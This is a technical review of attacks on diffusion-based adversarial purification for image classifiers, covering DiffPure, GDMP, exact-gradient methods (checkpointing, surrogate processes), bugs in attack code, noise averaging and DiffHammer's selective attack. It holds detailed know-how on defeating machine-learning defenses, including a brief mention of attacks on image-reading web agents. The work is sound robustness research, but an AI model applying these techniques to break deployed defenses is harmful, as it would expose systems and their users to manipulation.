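# Attack losses aimed at the purifier in diffusion-based adversarial purification

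## How diffusion purification works and what an attacker can optimise

Adversarial purification defends an image classifier against images that someone has altered to make it misclassify them. Before the classifier receives an image, a generative model (a network trained to produce realistic images) rebuilds it. The rebuilt copy is meant to keep the content and lose the alteration. Since 2022 that model has usually been a diffusion model, which produces images by removing random noise in many small steps. Purification works without changing the classifier or knowing the attack in advance. The main alternative, adversarial training, requires both because developers train the classifier on altered images, and the protection often fails to carry over to other kinds of alteration.

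A purifier gives the attacker a second network to attack. Most attacks try only to change the classifier's output and treat the purifier as an obstacle. Some newer ones also try to disrupt the purifier's denoising. The reported robustness of purification has dropped a good deal under these attacks, but they appeared in the same years as better gradient computations and stricter tests, and it is not obvious which of these caused the drop.

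### Adversarial examples and the standard attacks

An adversarial example is an input that lies close to a correctly classified image but receives a different label. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines it as a valid image that lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original and for which the classifier gives its highest score to an incorrect class. The difference between the two images is the perturbation, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget.

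Work on diffusion purification mostly measures distance by the maximum norm, $\ell_\infty$. A limit on this norm restricts how much each colour value can change, but not how many values change. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, which lets the attacker move every red, green and blue value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes, the usual budget is 4/255. People rarely notice changes of this size.

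Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the common way to search within the budget. The attacker chooses a loss, a number that grows as the classifier comes closer to an error, computes its gradient with respect to the pixels, moves each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and clips the result back into the budget:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\big(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(F(x^{(k)}), y)\big)$$

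Here $F$ is the classifier, $y$ the correct label, $\eta$ the step size and $\Pi$ the clipping. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class. A margin loss is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class.

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to remove hand-tuning from robustness tests. It runs four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one with cross-entropy and one with a rescaled margin loss. The other two are FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and Square Attack, which only queries the model and uses no gradients. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack, so a stronger attack gives a lower figure. On more than 50 published models, AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy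 than the original papers reported in nearly every case.

Except for Square Attack, these methods are white-box, which means the attacker knows the architecture and weights of every network involved. Against a purifier, the attacker knows everything except the random noise the defense will draw. An adaptive attack is one that accounts for how the defense works.

### One pass through the purifier

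*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, the defense that most later attacks target. DiffPure runs an existing diffusion model, without retraining it, on the incoming image in two stages.

DiffPure first adds noise. In the formulation of Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, a single equation gives the noised image at any step $t$ of this forward process:

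$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

From here on, $\epsilon$ stands for Gaussian noise, no longer the budget. The coefficient $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of the factors $\alpha_s = 1-\beta_s$ up to step $t$, and the constants $\beta_s$ rise from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. By the last step, almost nothing of the image remains. DiffPure stops adding noise far earlier, at a time $t^*$ that is 0.1 of the full length on CIFAR-10 (100 steps) and 0.15 on ImageNet. At step 100, the image keeps about 95% of its amplitude, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1.

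The reverse process then removes the noise step by step. A neural network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$ takes the noisy image and the step number and returns an estimate of the noise in the image. Ho and colleagues trained it by adding known noise to clean images and minimising the squared error of the estimate. One reverse step is

$$x_{t-1} = \sigma_t z + \frac{x_t - b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}, \qquad b_t = \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

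The numerator subtracts a small part of the estimated noise, set by $b_t$. The term $\sigma_t z$ adds a little fresh noise $z$, except at the final step. When $t^*$ is 100 steps, the purifier calls the network about 100 times in sequence, and the classifier receives the final image, $x_0$. Because the purifier draws new noise throughout, two passes over the same input return slightly different images.

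Up to a factor, the noise estimate is also an estimate of the score, the gradient of the log density of noisy images: the score is approximately $-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. It gives the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. DiffPure's own description uses the score and continuous time, but Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, treat that version and the stepwise one as interchangeable. They also write out a useful rearrangement of the noising equation. Subtracting all the estimated noise at once gives a rough guess at the clean image from any step,

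$$\hat{x}_0 = \big(x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big)/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$$

so an attacker can look at what the purifier is heading towards without running it to the end.

The other standard target is GDMP, introduced in *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022). It differs from DiffPure in two ways. It purifies several times in a row with less noise each time, so that later rounds can remove what earlier ones left. It also guides the denoising by shifting the image at each step to bring it closer to an equally noised copy of the input. If the input is adversarial, this guidance pulls the result toward the adversarial image. The justification is that an adversarial image is still close to the clean one in pixel values, but Wang and colleagues warn that too strong a pull also preserves the perturbation.

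*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) gives GDMP's original settings as four rounds of 36 noising and 36 denoising steps against PGD, and one round with 45 forward steps on ImageNet. It also reports a later finding that GDMP was most robust without guidance when the attacker had gradients of the defense process. "GDMP" in a results table can therefore mean a guided or an unguided purifier.

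### Why noise should help, and how far the argument goes

Wang and colleagues give the defender's argument in its plainest form. Write the adversarial image as $x + \delta$, a clean image plus a perturbation, and put it into the noising equation:

$$x_{t^*} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\,x + \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\,\delta + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\;\epsilon$$

With a well-chosen $t^*$, the added noise is larger than the perturbation but smaller than the image signal, so it masks the perturbation and leaves the main content visible. The denoiser, trained only on clean images, then returns a natural image of the same class.

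On the −1 to 1 scale, a budget of 8/255 is 0.063, and the noise at step 100 is about five times as large at each pixel. Across a whole image, however, the perturbation can be much larger than the noise along its own direction. If it uses the full budget on all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, its Euclidean length is about 3.3 after noising. The noise is spread over every direction, so its standard deviation along the perturbation's direction is only 0.32. A network sensitive to that direction can still respond to the perturbation.

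Nie and colleagues support the argument with a theorem that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of noised clean images and noised adversarial images decreases as the noise increases. The theorem does not establish how close the distributions are at the $t^*$ that DiffPure uses. A second theorem bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean one by the size of the perturbation plus terms that grow with $t^*$. That bound is smallest at $t^* = 0$, where no purification happens, so it describes the harm of adding noise but not the benefit. Neither theorem addresses whether purification preserves the label. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, illustrate how the label can change with a toy distribution that has peaks at −1 and +1. A sample that starts at +1 can, after noising, denoise to −1, which produces a natural output in the wrong class.

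A probabilistic version of the argument treats the purified image $\hat{x}$ as a random draw whose probability is proportional to

$$p(\hat{x})\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\bar\alpha_{t^*}\,\lVert \hat{x}-x_{\text{in}}\rVert^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_{t^*})}\right)$$

where $p$ is the density of natural images and $x_{\text{in}}$ the input. Unnatural outputs are improbable, and so are outputs far from the input. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, object that this holds only if the network estimates the score correctly. The network is itself a trained model with errors, and an attacker who controls its input can look for those errors. Their objection is the basic reason to think of the purifier as a target at all.

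In an early test of DiffPure, Nie and colleagues used AutoAttack at 8/255 on 512 CIFAR-10 images and reported robust accuracies of 70.64% with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier and 71.29% with the larger WideResNet-70-16. The best adversarially trained models in their comparison that used no extra data did worse, at 65.24% and 66.60%. On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffPure scored between 40.93% and 44.39%, depending on the classifier. The CIFAR-10 figures became the target for later attacks and are now outdated, since Li and colleagues measured 45.83% on the same defense with a more thorough PGD attack and an ordinary classification loss.

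In one of DiffPure's ablations, Nie and colleagues replaced the random reverse process with a deterministic one, and robust accuracy on WideResNet-28-10 fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. They attributed the difference to the protective effect of randomness. Under Li and colleagues' stronger attack, robust accuracy was 45.83% with a random sampler and 41.21% with a deterministic one. The set-ups differ in detail, but the comparison suggests that much of the apparent protection came from the difficulty of attacking a random defense properly.

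### The attack problem and the places to attach a loss

Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, write the standard attack on a purified classifier as

$$\max_{\tilde{x}}\; L\big(F(P(\tilde{x})),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, \tilde{x}) \le \delta_{\max}$$

where $P$ is the whole purification, noising and denoising together, and $\delta_{\max}$ is the budget. End-to-end PGD solves this problem by differentiating through classifier and purifier at once. The formula puts the loss at the very end of the computation, on the classifier's output, but a white-box attacker can compute every quantity along the way and attach a loss to any of them.

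| Place | What the attacker reads there | A loss that fits | Needs a class label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate states | Noised images and partly denoised images at the same step | Distance between the two | No |
| Noise predictions | The network's output $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$ | Error against the noise actually added | No |
| Purified image | $P(\tilde{x})$ | Distance from the clean image, or closeness to an image of another class | Only in the second case |
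| Classifier output | $F(P(\tilde{x}))$ | Cross-entropy or margin | Yes |

The first three rows contain purifier losses, and the last row contains classification losses. An attacker can also maximise a weighted sum of the two kinds. DiffAttack does this, with its deviated-reconstruction loss (top row) as the purifier term.

The position of a loss determines how many network calls its gradient passes back through. With 100 reverse steps, the gradient of a classification loss passes through the classifier and then 100 calls to the denoising network, while the gradient of a loss on the state ten steps into the denoising passes through ten. If long chains of calls degrade gradients, a loss applied early in the denoising has a practical advantage, whatever it measures.

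However, only the classification loss measures what the attacker wants, which is a wrong label. A purifier loss is a proxy: the attacker can greatly disrupt the denoising and still get a distorted picture of a dog that the classifier labels as a dog. Kassis and colleagues also point out that the gradient of the classification loss already runs through the purifier, so an accurate end-to-end attack already changes the purifier's behaviour in the direction that produces errors. They argue that a separate purifier loss adds nothing once the gradients are correct. Kang and colleagues, by contrast, start from the experience that the gradients of a loss placed only at the end are too poor to use.

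### Loss, gradient and success rule

A reported robust accuracy depends on the loss the attacker maximises, how the attacker computes its gradient, and how the evaluator counts a successful attack. Changing any of these can raise or lower the reported accuracy even when the defense stays the same.

The choice of loss matters even without a purifier. Across 43 adversarially robust models, Croce and Hein's best general setting of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with a margin loss. This is partly because the cross-entropy gradient shrinks toward zero when the classifier is very confident.

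An attacker would ideally use the exact gradient, computed by differentiating through every purification step that ran. Storing 100 network calls to do this takes a great deal of memory, so researchers have often approximated the gradient. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, show how much can depend on the approximation. The DiffPure paper had used the adjoint method, which obtains the gradient by solving a second differential equation. Lee and Kim instead differentiated directly through a shortened denoising run, without using a purifier loss, and robust accuracy under PGD fell from 74.38% to 46.84%.

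The crudest approximation is BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation). The attacker runs the real defense in the forward pass but replaces it with a simple function, usually the identity, in the backward pass. In effect, the attacker finds a change to the purified image that would fool the classifier and applies it to the input. As *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, BPDA assumes that purification returns something close to the clean image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that blurring filters and JPEG compression stay close to the identity, whereas diffusion purifiers make larger structured changes even to clean images. This may explain why DiffPure kept 81.40% robust accuracy under BPDA but only 70.64% under AutoAttack with the same classifier. BPDA with the identity also discards the purifier's derivatives,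 which an attacker needs to optimise a loss on the denoising states.

Purification is random, so a gradient from one run reflects one draw of the noise, and the next draw may give a different direction. To reduce this variation, expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over several purifications of the same image before each PGD step. This takes a lot of compute. Li and colleagues used 200 PGD steps with 20 purifications each, which at 100 network calls per purification comes to 400,000 calls for every attacked image, not counting the backward passes.

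BPDA and EOT both remain in use. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tests defenses for AI agents that read web pages as images, applies BPDA through JPEG compression and EOT over two noise draws. On 60 web-shop pages defended by JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker was unaware of the defense and 8.3% under the adaptive attack. For diffusion purifiers, the field has moved toward exact gradients, though *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) still names memory and randomness as the main obstacles. Researchers also haven't settled on one attack. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites evidence that PGD with EOT is stronger than AutoAttack against these defenses, but uses AutoAttack with full gradients so that its results are comparable with those of adversarial training.

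The success rule is a choice of the evaluator. Early evaluations purified the final adversarial image once and checked the label, so luck could decide the outcome for any given image. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argued that this understates the risk, because an attacker can submit the same image again and wait for an unlucky draw. Two rules over $N$ purifications have since come into use:

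- **Worst-of-N robustness** is the share of test images for which all $N$ purifications lead to the correct label. One error counts as a break.
- **Majority-vote robustness** is the share for which the most common label among the $N$ purifications is correct. It describes a different defense, one that purifies several times and takes a vote.

Suppose an adversarial image fools the classifier in 10% of purifications, independently. A single test then finds no error 90% of the time. Worst-of-10 evaluation, which counts any error in ten purifications as a failure, finds no error on the same image only 35% of the time, since $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. A wrong majority requires six or more errors in ten purifications, which happens about once in 7,000 trials.

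The measured gaps between worst-of-10 and majority vote are also large. Kassis and colleagues ran AutoAttack with their corrected gradients against DiffPure on CIFAR-10 and found 17.19% robustness under worst-of-10 and 39.45% under majority vote. With BPDA, the figures were 32.81% and 72.27%. Which rule is fair depends on the deployment. Worst-of-10 has a natural meaning for a login system that can block an account after ten attempts, but a spam filter often cannot stop anyone from trying again. Kassis and colleagues argue that a single purification overstates robustness and worst-of-N understates it, and they recommend majority vote. The vote multiplies the computation for every classification by $N$, which is a serious drawback because Nguyen and colleagues measured about four seconds for one DiffPure pass on an ImageNet-sized image on an H100 graphics processor.

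Published attacks seldom change one of these factors alone. DiffAttack introduced its purifier loss together with a memory-saving way to backpropagate through the whole purifier, and reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 more than 20 points lower than under earlier attacks. DiffHammer introduced both a new way to select gradients and the stricter count over repeated purifications. Crediting either paper's main result to its new attack objective would require a comparison that holds the gradient computation and the counting rule fixed.

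## Why end-to-end PGD stalls against a purifier

In 2022, end-to-end attacks with an ordinary classification loss left DiffPure with about 70% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A year later, Lee and Kim used the same kind of loss and reduced that to about 47%, so the early attacks must have stalled for some reason other than the loss. Kang and colleagues blamed the purifier's randomness, the memory needed to differentiate through its chain of network calls, and the length of that chain, which can make gradients vanish or explode. Kassis and colleagues later also blamed mistakes in the attackers' code. The relative importance of these causes matters for purifier losses, because placing a loss early in the denoising shortens the chain but does not repair faulty code or average out noise.

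### Vanishing and exploding gradients

The gradient of a classification loss with respect to the input is a product of derivatives, one for each step between the input and the loss. As the number of steps increases, the product shrinks toward zero if most factors are smaller than one and grows very large if most are larger than one.

A purifier for one-pixel images shows where small and large factors come from. Suppose that only two natural images exist, with pixel values −1 and +1, and that both are equally common. The purifier adds Gaussian noise of variance 0.25 and then has to estimate the original from the noisy value $x$. The odds that the original was +1 are $e^{8x}$ to 1, and the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the two values weighted by those odds:

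$$D(x) = \frac{e^{8x}-1}{e^{8x}+1} = \tanh(4x), \qquad D'(x) = 4\,\mathrm{sech}^2(4x)$$

At $x = 1$ the slope is about 0.005. A noisy value of 1 is strong evidence for an original of +1, so a small change in it hardly affects the estimate. At $x = 0$ the slope is 4, because the two possible originals are equally likely and a small change in the noisy value shifts the estimate substantially. The slope exceeds 1 only within about 0.33 of the midpoint. An attack starts from a clean image, where the denoiser is nearly flat.

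Real purifiers spread the denoising over many steps, each of which changes the image only a little. The derivative of each step is therefore close to one, but small deviations from one compound. Multiplying 100 factors of 0.95 gives 0.006, and multiplying 100 factors of 1.05 gives about 130. Kang and colleagues point out that the denoising network also has tens of layers, so the whole chain has thousands. They base their argument for vanishing gradients mainly on this depth. Depth makes very small or very large gradients likely, but that does not mean these gradients hurt the attack.

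Under a maximum-norm budget, the size of the gradient mostly does not affect PGD's steps, because PGD uses only the sign of each entry. A small but correct gradient therefore does not stall PGD, and a large one does not make it overshoot. In the one-pixel example, an attacker who wants the purifier to return −1 has to lower $x$. With a step size of 0.1, PGD lowers $x$ by 0.1 whether the slope is 0.005 or 4. An attack that multiplied the step size by the slope would move only 0.0005 from $x = 1$ and get stuck.

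Small gradients can still weaken the attack indirectly. If a gradient entry rounds to zero, its pixel does not move. More often, the problem is that an error of a given size is more likely to flip the sign of a small entry. Kassis and colleagues found one such error in the graphics-card library that PyTorch uses, which can choose a different convolution routine when the attack code recomputes a step. The error changed the gradient by less than 0.01% of its length, but they removed it because it could flip signs where the gradient is tiny. The size of errors and noise relative to the gradient therefore matters, and the remaining causes all involve errors or noise.

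### Memory and the substitutes for an exact gradient

To differentiate through a network, standard software stores every layer's internal values from the forward pass. For a purifier, this memory grows in proportion to the number of steps. Kang and colleagues cite an earlier attack that stored everything and so could handle only 14 steps on CIFAR-10, whereas DiffPure uses about 100. Other researchers replaced the exact gradient with approximations that need less memory.

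| Gradient | How the attacker obtains it | Where errors come from |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | Treats the purifier's derivative as the identity | The real derivative can be far from the identity |
| Adjoint method | Solves a second differential equation | Numerical errors in the solver |
| Surrogate process | Differentiates a run with fewer, larger steps | The shorter run is not the one the defense uses |
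| Checkpointing | Recomputes and differentiates one step at a time | Any mismatch between the original and recomputed step |

BPDA fails when the purifier removes the change made by following the classifier's gradient. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have equal values in natural images, so the purifier replaces both with their average. Suppose also the loss rises by 3 for each unit added to the first purified pixel and falls by 1 for each unit added to the second. BPDA raises the first input pixel and lowers the second by the same amount, and averaging cancels the two changes. The exact gradient is positive for both pixels, because raising either one raises both purified values equally. Raising both by $\eta$ increases the loss by $2\eta$.

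Attacks on diffusion purifiers are much weaker without the purifier's derivatives. Lee and Kim measured 81.45% robust accuracy for DiffPure under BPDA and 46.84% when they differentiated through a shortened purification. For GDMP, the figures were 75.59% and 24.06%. The attacks in those comparisons could differ in more than the gradient, but Wang and colleagues isolated its effect by removing only the purifier's derivatives from their DiffHammer attack. The share of purifications that the classifier labelled correctly then rose by 27 percentage points for DiffPure and 30 for GDMP.

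The adjoint method computes the purifier's gradients without storing the network's intermediate values. These gradients are exact in theory, but in practice they depend on the numerical solver. Lee and Kim checked this on SODEF, a defense that has no diffusion model but also relies on a solver, and is small enough to differentiate directly. The classifier alone had a robust accuracy of 53.69%. With SODEF added, robust accuracy under AutoAttack appeared to rise to 57.76% when the attack used adjoint gradients, but fell to 49.28% when it used exact ones.

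Lee and Kim proposed the surrogate process as an alternative for purifiers that do not fit in memory. A diffusion model can remove the same total amount of noise in a few large steps or many small ones. An attacker can therefore replace 100 steps with, for example, ten, differentiate through all ten, and test the adversarial image on the full 100-step defense. The gradient is correct for the ten-step purifier, which differs slightly from the defense. Fewer steps also mean fewer random draws, which Lee and Kim also consider a benefit. The approximation weakens the attack somewhat. Against DiffPure, Kassis and colleagues found a majority-vote robustness of 43.75% with surrogate gradients and 39.45% with exact ones, using the same attack and ten purifications per vote in both cases.

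Gradient checkpointing avoids the approximation altogether. The attacker first runs the purifier and saves only the partly denoised image after each step, without the network's internal values. Then the attacker works backward from the output. For each step, the code loads the saved image, runs that one step again with its internal values kept, computes the derivative and frees the memory. If $x'_t$ is the partly denoised image at time $t$ and $f_r$ is one denoising step, the calculation is

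$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_{t+1}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_t}\;\frac{\partial f_r(x'_{t+1})}{\partial x'_{t+1}}$$

Only one step's internal values are in memory at any time. The saved images take far less memory, about 12 kilobytes each for CIFAR-10, so 100 saved steps take little more than a megabyte. This approach requires one additional forward pass.

Kang and colleagues were the first to use checkpointing against a diffusion purifier. For a batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images and 20 purification steps, their attack needed about 2.8 GB of memory, compared with 38.8 GB for the earlier method. The earlier method ran out of memory at 30 steps, but theirs could run 1,000 with almost no increase in memory. Both took about the same time per step.

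Memory has not been a reason to avoid exact gradients since 2023, and ordinary attacks improved as soon as researchers used exact gradients. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combined checkpointing with a 20-step PGD attack on the classification loss and measured robust accuracies of 55.96% for DiffPure and 40.97% for GDMP. GDMP's original evaluation had reported about 90%.

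### Mistakes in the gradient code

Checkpointing gives an exact gradient only if each recomputed step is identical to the original. If a step differs, the program still runs and returns a gradient of the right shape, so the researcher gets no warning. Kassis and colleagues found several such mismatches and measured the effect of each by computing the gradient with and without it, using the same noise.

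One mismatch comes from rounding in the time value that the denoising network takes as input. The standard library for solving stochastic differential equations, torchsde, stores the starting time in PyTorch's number format and subtracts small increments from it. Checkpointing code that does the same subtraction with ordinary Python numbers produces slightly different times, and the discrepancies build up over the run. For one CIFAR-10 image, Kassis and colleagues found that the resulting gradient error exceeded 90% of the length of the correct gradient once the purification time $t^*$ reached 0.03. At 0.1, DiffPure's usual setting, it was 100%. They infer from the library's popularity that several earlier attacks probably had this fault.

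Basic checkpointing misses part of the gradient in guided purifiers such as GDMP. GDMP compares the partly denoised image with the input at every step, so the input affects the result through these comparisons as well as through the chain of denoised images, but basic checkpointing follows only the chain. The guidance term is itself a gradient, so differentiating it requires second derivatives, which automatic differentiation software does not keep by default. When Kassis and colleagues left out the guidance paths, the error grew steeply with the length of the purification until it was larger than the correct gradient. The omission is most serious for MimicDiffusion, a defense that generates its output from pure noise and uses the input only for guidance. The MimicDiffusion paper reported 92.67% robust accuracy, but with the guidance paths restored, Kassis and colleagues measured 25.78%,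 even under a majority vote over 128 purifications.

The third fault they describe is in DiffHammer's code. It runs the denoising with small steps, as the defense does, but computes derivatives as though the steps were larger and applies them to images saved from the small steps. Lee and Kim's surrogate process, by contrast, uses the large steps for both the denoising and the derivatives. When the large steps were twice the size of the small ones, as in DiffHammer's experiments, the error in the gradient was about as large as the correct gradient.

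These figures show that the gradients were wrong, but they don't measure how much the errors weakened PGD. Kassis and colleagues interpret an error of 100% as a gradient nearly at right angles to the correct one, but a gradient that points in exactly the right direction and is close to zero in length also has an error of nearly 100%, and length doesn't affect PGD's steps. The share of pixels with the wrong sign would be a better measure. The measurements also come from a single image. Stronger evidence that the errors weakened PGD is that plain end-to-end attacks became much more effective after Kassis and colleagues corrected the gradients.

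An attack can also compute correct gradients but discard its best result. Liu and colleagues found that the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised defenses accepted a candidate image as adversarial after a single misclassification, which might have been luck. They changed the code to test each candidate 20 times and keep the one that the classifier got wrong most often. DiffPure's robust accuracy then fell from 62.11% to 56.25%, almost the same as under PGD. The fault probably explains part of why Lee and Kim had earlier measured 63.60% for DiffPure under AutoAttack but only 46.84% under the simpler PGD.

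### Noise in the gradient

Even an exact gradient is exact only for one draw of the purifier's noise. EOT averages over several draws, and the number of draws determines how often PGD moves a pixel in the right direction. Suppose a pixel's gradient has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ across draws. The average over $N$ draws then has the correct sign with a probability of roughly

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{N}\,\frac{|\mu|}{s}\right)$$

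where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the mean is a tenth of the standard deviation, one draw gives the correct sign 54% of the time, ten draws 62% and 64 draws 79%. Shrinking every gradient by the same factor changes $\mu$ and $s$ equally and leaves the probability as it was. This is why noise can stall PGD when small gradients alone cannot.

The one-pixel purifier also shows why a few draws can be unrepresentative. For an input at +1, the added noise moves the pixel into the steep region around the midpoint in about 9% of draws. Those draws raise the average slope to about 0.27, roughly fifty times the slope in a typical draw. Ten draws all miss the steep region about 40% of the time. With one pixel, the gradient's sign is still correct, but in a real image the rare, steep draws also determine much of the average gradient's direction.

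Kassis and colleagues measured the noise for one CIFAR-10 image purified by DiffPure. For each number of draws, they computed 20 separate averages and recorded each one's distance from the average farthest from it. The distance fell sharply at first and levelled off near 64 draws. Earlier attacks had typically used 10 to 20. In theory, the error falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of draws, so going from 64 to 128 still removes more than a quarter of it, but little error remains by then.

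When Liu and colleagues increased the number of noise draws per step in a 20-step PGD attack from one to ten, robust accuracy fell from 69.04% to 55.96% for DiffPure and from 53.13% to 40.97% for GDMP. They also found that adding draws moved the attack direction closer to the best direction for a known noise draw, though each additional draw helped less.

Researchers used so few draws because the attacks take so long to run. Liu and colleagues needed about seven days on eight high-end graphics cards to attack 1,024 ImageNet images with 200 PGD steps and 20 draws per step. Some of this time was avoidable, because standard attack software purified the copies one after another. Kassis and colleagues purified them in parallel, and one attack step on a CIFAR-10 image then took about 17 seconds with ten draws and 53 seconds with 128. Running the 128 draws in sequence would have taken more than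 half an hour.

### What happens when the attacker knows the noise

To find out how much of the defense's robustness comes from randomness, Liu and colleagues gave the attacker the exact noise values that the defense would later use in the test. A real attacker could get these values by learning the random number generator's seed, but the setup is mainly a diagnostic. They tested a DiffPure-style defense with a smaller diffusion model on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

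| Noise the attacker knows | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| Noise added in the forward process | 45.41% |
| Noise added in the reverse process | 35.25% |
| Both | 16.80% |

The classifier had a robust accuracy of 0% without a purifier. Purification with known noise raised this to only 16.80%, and the other 30 points came from the attacker not knowing the noise. If the forward noise were enough to drown out the perturbation, as DiffPure is usually explained, knowing the noise would help the attacker much less. Liu and colleagues also tested a purifier with a deterministic reverse process, and it lost nearly all its robustness once the attacker knew the forward noise.

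The test is also the best available evidence on vanishing gradients. In all four rows, the chain of network calls is equally long and the attack's classification loss comes at the end of it. If depth had made the gradients useless, knowing the noise would not have helped, but it let the attack break most of the images it had failed to break before. Depth may still weaken the attack, since about one image in six survived, but it cannot be the main obstacle for this purifier.

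However, the test does not measure how well an attacker could do without knowing the noise. A perturbation tailored to one draw may fail on the next, and perhaps no perturbation works on all of them. To investigate this, Liu and colleagues restricted the defense to 128 known sets of noise and averaged the gradient over all of them. A step in the averaged direction raised the loss much less than a step tailored to a single set. They concluded that no single direction is effective against every draw. But they took only one gradient step from each clean image, so a longer attack might still find a perturbation that works on most draws.

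### DiffHammer and the case against averaging

More draws bring the estimated average gradient closer to the true average. That helps only if the true average is a good direction to follow, and Wang and colleagues argue that for diffusion purifiers it often is not. Suppose a perturbation of +1 fools the classifier in half of the purifications and a perturbation of −1 fools it in the other half. At zero, the two groups' gradients cancel, so PGD stays there and the attack fails. An attacker who ignored one group would fool the classifier in half of the purifications. Under worst-of-10 evaluation, where the attack needs only one of ten purifications to fail, that attacker would succeed with a probability of 99.9%.

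They call this conflict the gradient dilemma and prove that it can occur. The proof divides purifications into groups $A$ and $B$ with probabilities $P(A)$ and $P(B)$. Each group's loss, $L_A$ or $L_B$, has a single peak, at the perturbation $r_A$ or $r_B$. Averaging does worse than attacking one group if the peaks are far enough apart:

$$\lVert r_A - r_B\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \frac{8}{m}\,\max\{P(A)\,L_A(r_A),\; P(B)\,L_B(r_B)\}$$

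Here $m$ measures how sharply the losses fall away from their peaks. The losses of real networks have many peaks, so the theorem describes a possible failure, and experiments are needed to find how often it occurs.

DiffHammer tries to find the largest group of purifications that one perturbation can fool, and to attack only that group. Each iteration has four parts:

1. The attack purifies the current image $N$ times, usually ten, and records for each copy the loss $L_i$ and its gradient $g_i$ with respect to the purified image. These gradients are cheap because they pass only through the classifier.
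2. It searches for one small change $\Delta$ that would fool as many copies as possible, and gives each copy a weight $q_i = \sigma(L_i + \Delta^{\top} g_i)$, where $\sigma$ is an increasing function with values between 0 and 1. A copy that the shared change would probably fool gets a high weight.
3. It averages the gradients with these weights and sends the result backward through just one representative purification. Wang and colleagues call this gradient grafting.
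4. It blends the new gradient with those of earlier iterations and passes it to a standard attack such as AutoAttack's version of PGD.

Grafting replaces ten compute-intensive backward passes with one. It assumes that the purifications have similar derivatives, which is weaker than BPDA's assumption that the derivative is the identity. In an ablation by Wang and colleagues, using all ten backward passes improved the attack on DiffPure by only 3.5 percentage points. The attack also uses the ten purifications to test the previous iteration's image, so counting errors over them takes no extra computation.

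The paper's main experiment used 512 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. The table gives the average share of correct purifications, followed by worst-of-10 robustness. LM is a purifier that adjusts the image to reduce the diffusion model's prediction error. DMI is an older attack that combines momentum with random changes to the input.

| Attack | DiffPure | GDMP | LM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with EOT | 52.73% / 31.05% | 49.41% / 36.91% | 17.99% / 9.38% |
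| DMI | 45.64% / 25.20% | 43.40% / 32.42% | 38.81% / 23.83% |
| DiffHammer | 42.54% / 22.66% | 41.64% / 27.54% | 16.15% / 8.01% |

DiffHammer was the strongest attack on all three defenses. It came close to its best result within about 20 iterations, while PGD had not lowered DiffPure's average robustness to that level after 150. The advantage was larger on a ten-class subset of ImageNet at 4/255, where DiffPure's average robustness was 54.30% under PGD and 38.36% under DiffHammer. DiffHammer's advantage disappeared when the classifier was adversarially trained. Wang and colleagues attribute this to smoother classifier gradients, which reduce the conflict between purifications.

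They also looked for the conflict directly. After the attack on DiffPure, 46.3% of images fooled the classifier in some purifications and not in others. The gradients of the purifications that DiffHammer selected differed clearly from those of the rest. In ordinary attacks, a perturbation updated on new purifications often stopped working on those from the previous iteration.

None of this establishes that DiffHammer's strength comes from selection. The attack also carries gradients from one iteration to the next and uses a different update rule from the PGD baseline, and the published ablations do not include a version that weights all purifications equally and keeps everything else the same. DMI, which does not use selection, comes within about three points of DiffHammer on DiffPure, so much of the gain may come from steadier updates, at least on that defense.

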